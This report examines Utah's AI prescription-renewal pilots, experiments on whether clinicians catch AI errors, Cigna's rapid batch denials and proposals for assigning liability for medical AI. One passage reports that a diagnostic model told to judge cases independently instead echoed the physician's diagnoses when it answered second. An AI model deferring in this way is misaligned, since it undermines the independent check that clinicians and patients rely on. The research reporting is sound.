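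The evidence before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched 99.2 per cent of the time. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is different from renewing a pill that a patient has taken for years.

The office acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the pilot helps patients. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, his 30 per cent includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them.

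### Who gains if the software asks for help less often

The state office called the AI's overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz, however, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

Doctronic has a financial reason to send fewer cases to doctors, although the state says in its public answers that a company gains nothing by doing so. Patients whose requests the software does not clear can have a free video visit, which normally costs $39. If all 280 such patients in the table took one, the visits would be worth $10,920 at that price, while the 1,000 requests would bring in at most $4,000 in fees. The state therefore has good reason to check the cases the software approves as closely as the ones it refers.

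The $4 renewal fee is also unlikely to cover the cost of reviewing every renewal, so Doctronic's business depends on reaching the later phases. The company employs the doctors whose rates of agreement with the AI help determine when it reaches them.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on the licensing of doctors, asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after the launch. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

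The state refused the next day. It said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It also noted that the board's role is advisory. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told ABC News that members had essentially learned "you don't have a say in it".

If the office is right about how doctors work through their queues, the board overstated how much thought goes into an ordinary refill. Board members had little money at stake, because American doctors generally earn nothing for approving a refill unless they see the patient first. But the state's reply dealt only with phase one, in which it promised that doctors would review each case. It did not settle the board's main concern, which was what would happen once those reviews stopped.

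The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, focused on the later phases in a June letter to the board. It opposed autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. It argued that the software's agreement with reviewing doctors is not enough to show this, and it wanted to know whether the software misses important problems or works worse for some groups of patients. The College also considered liability unresolved and wanted clarity about who is responsible before any reduction in physician review.

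Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI prescribing should meet standards like those for human doctors, though he does not oppose it. He told ABC News that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". Doctronic's waiver does let software do what otherwise requires a licence, but it covers only one task for a year, and the state can cancel it at will. A doctor's licence lasts for years and covers nearly all of medicine.

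The dispute changed how the state reviews proposals. The office and the board set up a joint working group, and the state asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Proposals now go to the working group before approval, and new ones will also need review by outside evaluators.

### Whether the FDA could step in

Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the agreement, Doctronic must still obey federal law and obtain any federal permission it needs. Its executives consider the service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell ABC News whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

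Some experts think Doctronic needs FDA clearance, because the agency oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. While a doctor reviews every renewal, Doctronic can at least argue that the Cures Act exemption for decision support covers its system. That argument will be much harder to make in the later phases, when the software sends orders straight to the pharmacy.

Federal law also restricts who may prescribe, which may be one reason the state keeps a licensed doctor's name on every renewal. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency could still intervene later, and in the meantime a patient's lawyer could point out that no federal regulator had reviewed the software.

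### Psychiatric drugs, acne and other states

Utah's second prescribing agreement was with Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substances. The software must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

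Legion's agreement sets stricter conditions than Doctronic's for reducing doctors' review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, reviewing doctors must agree with the software in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, and in more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's original agreement lists how often doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no required percentage. Doctronic's results of 91 and 97 per cent are both below Legion's first target, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

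Even Legion's test is fairly easy to pass by luck. It allows four disagreements in 250 requests, so software that doctors would disagree with 3 per cent of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. The test also cannot rule out rare but serious errors, since 250 cases without one are consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 80.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions. The other two pilots cover first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Expect Fitness runs the pelvic floor pilot.

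Nolla Health's acne pilot is the first to let software start a treatment. It will cost patients from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Mello had warned that companies might gradually expand what their systems do with less scrutiny than they faced at first. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within nine months, though through a separate agreement with its own review. The new pilot may be safer, because Nolla can treat only mild acne with creams and other skin products, and a mistake there would usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

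The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These health systems keep their own patient records, so if they tested renewals, they could give the software the laboratory results that Doctronic often lacks and see which patients were later hospitalized.

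Other states are taking similar steps. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes, Wyoming has also begun waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Even with a sandbox, each state would have to waive its own licensing rules and decide whose name goes on the prescription before software could prescribe.

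## Whether a clinician's sign-off catches the machine's errors

Doctronic's doctors approve each renewal in Utah because the state expects them to catch the software's mistakes. Device labels with instructions for radiologists to review every result, and state laws requiring clinicians to check AI-written records, rest on the same assumption. The high agreement between Utah's doctors and the software doesn't show whether the doctors catch its mistakes, because they may be approving wrong outputs along with right ones. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers know which outputs are wrong.

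### When a second look adds errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong output but can also spoil a right one. Let e be the share of outputs the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and o the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. In 1,000 cases the software makes 1,000 × e errors. Review removes 1,000 × e × c of them and adds 1,000 × (1 − e) × o new ones. It therefore reduces the total only if

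c/o > (1 − e)/e

The table follows a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 9.5 | About 45 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 9.8 | About 24 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | About 17 |

This reviewer reduces total errors if the software is wrong more than about 3.2 per cent of the time, and increases them if it is wrong less often. Better software therefore needs a more selective reviewer. At an error rate of 1 per cent, c has to be more than 99 times o for the review to reduce errors.

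The table treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the software clears scans as normal, its errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are needless recalls. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer finds 6 missed cancers and recalls about 10 healthy people. The review is worth doing if a missed cancer is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless recall, and most people would put the ratio far higher. If instead every output is an alarm that the reviewer can only accept or dismiss, the same reviewer spares 6 people a needless test but dismisses about 10 real cancers. Multiplying c/o by the harm of a software error divided by the harm of a reviewer's error, before comparing it with (1 − e)/e, accounts for the difference in harm.

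### How many errors reviewers catch

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues measured fairly directly how often doctors catch AI errors. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and that doctors left 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

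In the best-known experiment on images, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

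Readers can also miss a cancer because the software didn't mark it. In 2026 Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

Both mammography experiments included far more machine errors than radiologists would see in a real screening program. They show that these errors can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a reader who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks has less reason to look for one.

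Experience helps clinicians catch the AI's errors in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers looking for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63 per cent of the time without the marks and 23 per cent with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63 per cent of the time either way. However, there were only 30 readings per group, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did show automation bias.

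Training has a weaker record. Qazi and colleagues gave an AI model's suggestions on six cases to 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that those physicians scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

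### Do explanations help?

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing doctors why the software reached its answer is a common remedy, but in this experiment pictures explaining the advice did not solve the problem.

Citations may make clinicians less likely to catch the machine's errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a dermatology assistant that cites textbooks and guidelines. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and sources and could change their own answers. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no citation supporting the wrong one, but in only 8 of the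 23 where they thought a citation did.

The counts are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, the result casts some doubt on the Cures Act exemption, which depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. A source can discuss the right disease without supporting the answer, and a doctor who finds a relevant paragraph may stop checking.

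None of this is peculiar to machines. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

### Where review works

Reviewers catch many more errors when they have their own information to compare with the output. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The reduction was nearly nine-tenths, compared with about a third in the experiment on patient messages. A doctor checking one of these notes knows what was said, as with AI scribes. Omissions are still hard to catch, and checking takes time. In a simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

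Doctors in another study revised AI-written explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care, and thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of the texts. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* estimates that 85.4 per cent of the revised drafts' scores were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6 per cent for texts by doctors alone and 53.3 per cent for texts by the AI alone. The doctors' revisions clearly improved the AI's drafts, although the scenarios were invented and came from one hospital.

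AI that points to a suspicious spot also tends to help, since the doctor can easily inspect the spot. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with software than without it. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients by Repici and colleagues, software that marked possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. These trials show that doctors do better with the software than without it, but they didn't test the assumption behind sign-off rules, that a doctor's review improves on the software alone.

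### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Several trials of diagnosis from written cases have made that comparison. Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose six complex cases with or without GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) had 70 physicians work with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, hard cases with or without GPT-5's suggestions.

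| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, general medicine | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett, general medicine | 75% | 82–85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda, skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The first two rows are marks for reasoning, and the last two are shares of correct answers. The two figures for the AI alone in Everett et al. are based on only 30 sampled answers, and its lead over the assisted doctors could be chance. AI usually raised the doctors' scores, and in every trial the AI scored highest by itself.

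Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to calculate c and o. The assistant was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of those 92, so c was about 34 per cent. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the assistant was right, so o was about 10 per cent. The ratio c/o was roughly 3, but with an error rate of 12.5 per cent it would have to exceed 7 for the physicians' review to reduce errors. The physicians finished with 128 errors, 36 more than if they had accepted all the assistant's answers.

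*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, while the pathologists' diagnosis was wrong in 460, nearly four times as many. The AI still helped them a great deal, since 477 of their 4,804 correct assisted diagnoses had been wrong without it.

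Many of these losses came from ignoring good advice. In the kidney trial, doctors were initially wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected only 85. Just one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect". He suggests letting AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to clinicians.

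The same reviewer can show both automation bias, which means accepting the machine's errors, and automation neglect, which means overriding its correct advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 AI-assisted estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. AI advice led them to reverse their judgment 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. Time pressure did not make the bad reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

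Reviews of the wider literature are somewhat more favourable. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85 per cent of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Another analysis, of 52 healthcare studies, is described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. It found that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

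These results don't apply directly to sign-off, for two reasons. First, written cases favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic can notice that the patient looks ill or has misunderstood a question. Second, in most of these trials the doctor was making a diagnosis with help, while a doctor who signs off starts from a finished answer. That doctor probably overrules the software less often, which would spoil fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones, so c/o could rise or fall.

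### Do doctors and software miss the same cases?

A careful reviewer can still catch only errors that they would not have made themselves. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that compares 1,000 diagnoses by doctors working alone with a model's diagnoses of the same cases. The doctors are wrong in 95 cases, the model in 75, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. A doctor who never deferred to the model could correct at most 60 of its 75 errors, or 80 per cent, and would correct fewer if they sometimes deferred.

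Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that lesions radiologists struggle with on mammograms are also difficult for AI. They know of no hospital that has published this kind of count for its own patients, so the usual ceiling on c is unknown.

One proposal is that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. The first step resembles the two-look routine that made mock jurors more lenient. The reasoning behind this step is plausible, but Everett and colleagues' trial gives it little support. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about as well overall as those who answered first, and better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

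One explanation is that the AI also deferred to the physician. Everett's team had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but in a later check of 58 sampled cases, its answer included all of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the software as well as the software's answer from the doctor.

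### Loss of skill after working with AI

Review also depends on doctors keeping the skill to do the task unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI for colonoscopy with the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

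The study has drawn reasonable objections. It did not assign patients or periods at random, and it covered only three months before AI was introduced and three months after. Once AI was available, the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may have differed from those examined earlier. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but seasonal changes or other trends at the centres could explain part of it.

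A Norwegian trial found no overall drop in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 29.7 per cent before the AI was introduced and 30.0 per cent after it was removed. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

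Both findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI, but that would not help where the software stays on permanently. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss, since small polyps were not counted and some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

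### Cigna's 1.2-second approvals

In these experiments, the doctor at least looks at the case. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors signed off on denials of payment without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

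Insurance laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Its PxDx system checked each test or procedure against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. It marked mismatches for denial, and doctors approved the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

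Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care because of them. It would not give further details. The Hospitalist reported that patients later brought a class action in California, alleging that Cigna had not given their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

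PxDx is an extreme case. Its doctors never met the patients, and their employer saved money when they agreed with the software. A hospital doctor has stronger reasons to find a mistake. But outsiders learned how little the PxDx doctors reviewed before signing only from the company's internal records.

California tightened its rules with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history, which a doctor could hardly do without opening the file. But like the state laws on AI-written records, the law sets no minimum review time, so enforcing it would probably require records of how long each review took, like Cigna's.

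### Blame without control

Critics of sign-off argue that it protects companies more than patients. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over it. Lawton and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI errors they had no realistic way to prevent.

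The experiments support much of this charge. A doctor who signs is generally answerable for a careless failure to catch an error, yet reviewers in several studies caught only about a third of the errors, partly because seeing the software's answer changed what they noticed. But doctors are not always "without control". Taib's readers could find most of the missed cancers when they worked alone, and a doctor can usually refuse to sign. Doctors have much less control when their employer allows a few seconds per case, or when the fault shows up only across thousands of patients, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

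Doctors may already be getting some of the blame for errors involving AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution has received its first negligence claims in which AI was a possible factor. The body that licenses British doctors has also received complaints about doctors' misuse of AI. A doctor could lose the right to practise even where the NHS pays the damages.

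The main reply is that a named, responsible doctor gives injured patients recourse, and that without one they might have nobody to sue. A patient may not know which company built the software or how it failed, but can find the doctor, who usually has insurance and answers to a licensing board. In the Alabama heart-screening case, the negligence claims against the doctors survived, while the one against HeartWise failed.

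Giving patients recourse is a good reason to make somebody answerable, but it doesn't show that the same person can catch the errors. Recourse comes after the injury, and a hospital or a company could provide it too. Cigna refused to cover Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test in a letter that had a doctor's name on it, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor read his medical record, seven months after the test.

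## Proposals for assigning responsibility

Several proposals would make a hospital or a company, rather than a doctor, compensate an injured patient. They can be compared using an example in which a man has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. Software classifies the X-ray as normal and the man goes home, although a careful radiologist would have seen a small tumour. Fourteen months later, a doctor finds lung cancer, which has spread in the meantime. Either the software issued the report on its own, or a radiologist signed it after a few seconds because the hospital's schedule allowed no more time.

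If a radiologist signed the report, the patient's obvious claim under American law is a malpractice suit against that radiologist, who could see the image and had the authority to disagree with the software but had almost no time to do so. If the software reported alone, the patient could sue the hospital for relying on it or the maker for a defect. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard, who co-wrote the grid of chemotherapy scenarios, expects the defendants in such cases to blame each other and notes that they may already have contracts that shift liability between them. His colleague Michelle Mello thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

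### Liability that follows control

The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever controlled the risk. Its framework for this, published on 29 October 2026, gives separate duties to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the software, according to *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors should not have to stand between AI and harm to patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

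In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws that, according to Bettelheim, would protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a product would be responsible for harm from the product's errors. The AMA's 2019 policy had put liability on developers only for autonomous AI.

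In the X-ray case, the patient would claim compensation from the maker, and also from the hospital if the hospital had required its radiologists to use the software. The maker knows the test results and can correct the software, so the prospect of paying gives it a reason to test carefully and fix faults. But the maker never sees the patient and may not hear about his cancer unless the hospital reports it. The hospital knows how long its radiologists spend on each X-ray and can give them more time.

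The maker decides what counts as using the software "as intended". If the label requires radiologists to review every X-ray carefully, one who signs off after a few seconds has not used the software as intended and could lose the protection. A maker could therefore keep liability with doctors by requiring a review that it knows hospitals will not give them time to do. A legislature could prevent this by disregarding such a requirement unless the maker has shown that doctors catch the software's errors in the time they normally have.

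The opposite worry is that doctors protected from the lawsuits they now face would have less reason to check the software's output. It is unclear how much this would harm patients. Reviewers in several experiments caught only about a third of the software's errors, which suggests the harm might be small, but none of them risked being sued, so the experiments cannot show how much the threat of a lawsuit helps.

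A hospital could also get around the rule on required products by calling the software optional and then scheduling so many X-rays that no radiologist could keep up without it. To prevent this, courts would have to look at workloads as well as written policies.

A vendor's contract could undo this arrangement through an indemnification clause, which requires the hospital to repay the vendor for any damages the vendor owes a patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses.

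The AMA represents doctors, whose liability its proposal would reduce. It has wanted to limit doctors' liability for AI since at least 2023, when it issued principles on the technology. In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA argued that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI, but there is little evidence for this claim. The AMA's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong, and requiring developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data would also help patients under any of the other proposals.

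Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for what their systems do. There are too few medical cases to say whether that holds for software used by doctors, and in the Alabama heart-screening case the negligence claim against the company failed. The AMA therefore probably needs legislation to get what it wants.

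### What hospitals, device makers and AI companies want

Hospitals want developers to do more of the monitoring. In December 2025 the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked the FDA for risk-based standards for vendors and developers to follow when measuring their devices' performance after deployment (AHA, 2025). In comments to the White House science office, the AHA also recommended keeping clinicians in the decision loop for algorithms that may affect care or access to it. If companies monitored the software and clinicians approved its output, the hospital itself would have relatively little to do.

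A hospital can count the tumours an AI system misses without seeing inside the software. The Michigan researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. Hospitals argue that flaws are hard to find in "black box" systems, but the difficulty lies in finding the cause of an error.

AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI. AdvaMed and the hospitals both want monitoring to depend on risk, so they may disagree more about who should pay for monitoring than about how much to do. Software that clears X-rays, for example, would need close monitoring under either side's principle, because a missed lung tumour can be fatal.

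Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Tanner, they disagree about who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading a result, ordering a scan and booking the appointment. Hospitals also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

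These companies' terms of use give some idea of their position. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bars customers from using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Like HeartWise's clause in the Alabama case, this puts a professional between the company and the patient.

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would write a similar division into federal law. Developers that published specified information about their models would be immune from many civil claims over errors in AI that professionals such as doctors use in their work. Professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. If the developer in the X-ray case had published this information, the radiologist who signed would pay instead of the developer.

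The bill would give developers a good reason to disclose error rates. The case for it is that professionals who know a tool's limits can choose when to rely on it. But a hospital radiologist usually doesn't choose the software or the time allowed for each X-ray. The developer would also have less reason to fix a fault once it had disclosed the error rate.

Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept a share of liability. Digital Diagnostics had already done so for IDx-DR, but a case that IDx-DR misses rarely leads to serious harm before the next annual exam. Few companies have offered to accept liability for products whose mistakes could kill patients.

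### Making the hospital answer for everything

Enterprise liability would make a hospital liable for any negligent injury in its care, whoever made the mistake. Many American radiologists work for independent groups, so a hospital can often deny responsibility for their errors. Under enterprise liability, a patient whose tumour was missed would sue the hospital whether or not a radiologist had signed the report.

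The idea of holding institutions liable instead of individual doctors is older than medical AI. President Clinton's advisers considered it for his 1993 health reform. American patients injured by a doctor employed by the Department of Veterans Affairs already sue the federal government rather than the doctor, and English patients sue the NHS trust.

Price and Cohen apply the idea to AI in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024). The same software can perform very differently from one hospital to another, as Epic's sepsis model did, and only the hospital can notice. Unlike the radiologist in the X-ray case, a hospital can also decide how many X-rays each radiologist reads in an hour, order a second reading, and switch the software off.

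If hospitals paid for every negligent miss, they would have a reason to test software before buying it and to keep counting errors afterwards. They would also weigh any savings on radiologists' time against the resulting claims. At present, a hospital that speeds up its radiologists can keep the savings while the radiologists' insurers pay part of the damages.

Some hospitals could not evaluate the software themselves. A small rural hospital might see only a handful of lung tumours a year, too few to tell good software from bad, and the developer may refuse to share the data needed to check it. Price and Cohen propose shifting liability to the developer when it keeps that information secret. This gives developers a reason to share their data, but a rural hospital would still have too few cases to test the software alone. It would need to pool its results with other hospitals, or buy only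 software that a larger hospital had tested on similar patients.

Another objection is that doctors might become careless if they could not be sued. NHS dermatologists already work under such an arrangement, and a regulator can still bar them from practising. The larger risk may be that a hospital internally blames staff for errors that its schedule made likely.

### Strict liability and compensation funds

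Strict liability would remove the arguments about fault that both the AMA's plan and enterprise liability allow. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a law, never enacted, that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court and would define AI systems as products, settling the question of whether software counts as a product.

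Strict product liability still requires a defect, and it is hard to say when a diagnostic error counts as a defect. Suppose the maker had truthfully said that its software misses 3 per cent of tumours. If the man's tumour was among those, the software worked as described. A court might still find a defect if a better design would have found his tumour, or if the software failed on the type of X-ray machine the hospital used. If neither was true, he might get no compensation.

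A legislature could go further and make the maker pay for every harmful miss that a careful radiologist would have avoided. But if this rule applied only to software, hospitals could prefer the more dangerous option. In the table, radiologists who read 20,000 X-rays harm eight patients by missing tumours, while software that reads the same X-rays harms four. One injured patient in four can prove negligence. These numbers are invented, but the cost of each successful claim, $344,197, is the average for American radiology claims between 2010 and 2025.

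| Rule | Claims paid for radiologists' misses | Claims paid for software's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | 2, costing $0.69 million | 1, costing $0.34 million |
| Negligence for radiologists, payment for every miss by software | 2, costing $0.69 million | 4, costing $1.38 million |
| Payment for every miss by either | 8, costing $2.75 million | 4, costing $1.38 million |

Under the mixed rule in the middle row, the software costs twice as much in damages as the radiologists, although it harms half as many patients. A hospital trying to limit its costs would therefore keep the radiologists. Applying the same rule to both restores the incentive to choose the safer option, and requiring payment for every miss also compensates patients who could not have proved negligence.

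In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argue for a no-fault scheme, in which patients claim from a fund or an insurer without suing anyone. Sweden's scheme covers injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided. The man with lung cancer would probably qualify because a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour, but he would still need evidence that finding it earlier would have helped him.

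The United States has previously used a fund to keep manufacturers in a market. Congress created a compensation programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven companies out of making childhood vaccines. A tax on the vaccines now finances it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease covered. A fund for X-ray software would need much more per use. To pay each of the four patients $100,000, it would have to collect $20 for each of the 20,000 X-rays.

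A flat charge would remove most of a company's reason to improve its software, because careful and careless companies would pay the same. The fund could instead charge each company according to the claims its software produced. Its staff could also spot patterns that private settlements hide, such as one program repeatedly missing tumours behind the heart. Both measures depend on patients learning that software had cleared their X-rays, so a law creating a fund would have to require hospitals to tell them.

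### Europe's new rules on defective software

From 9 December 2026, software counts as a product throughout the European Union (EU) under a revised Product Liability Directive, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, so older software stays under the 1985 rules. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and some may be late.

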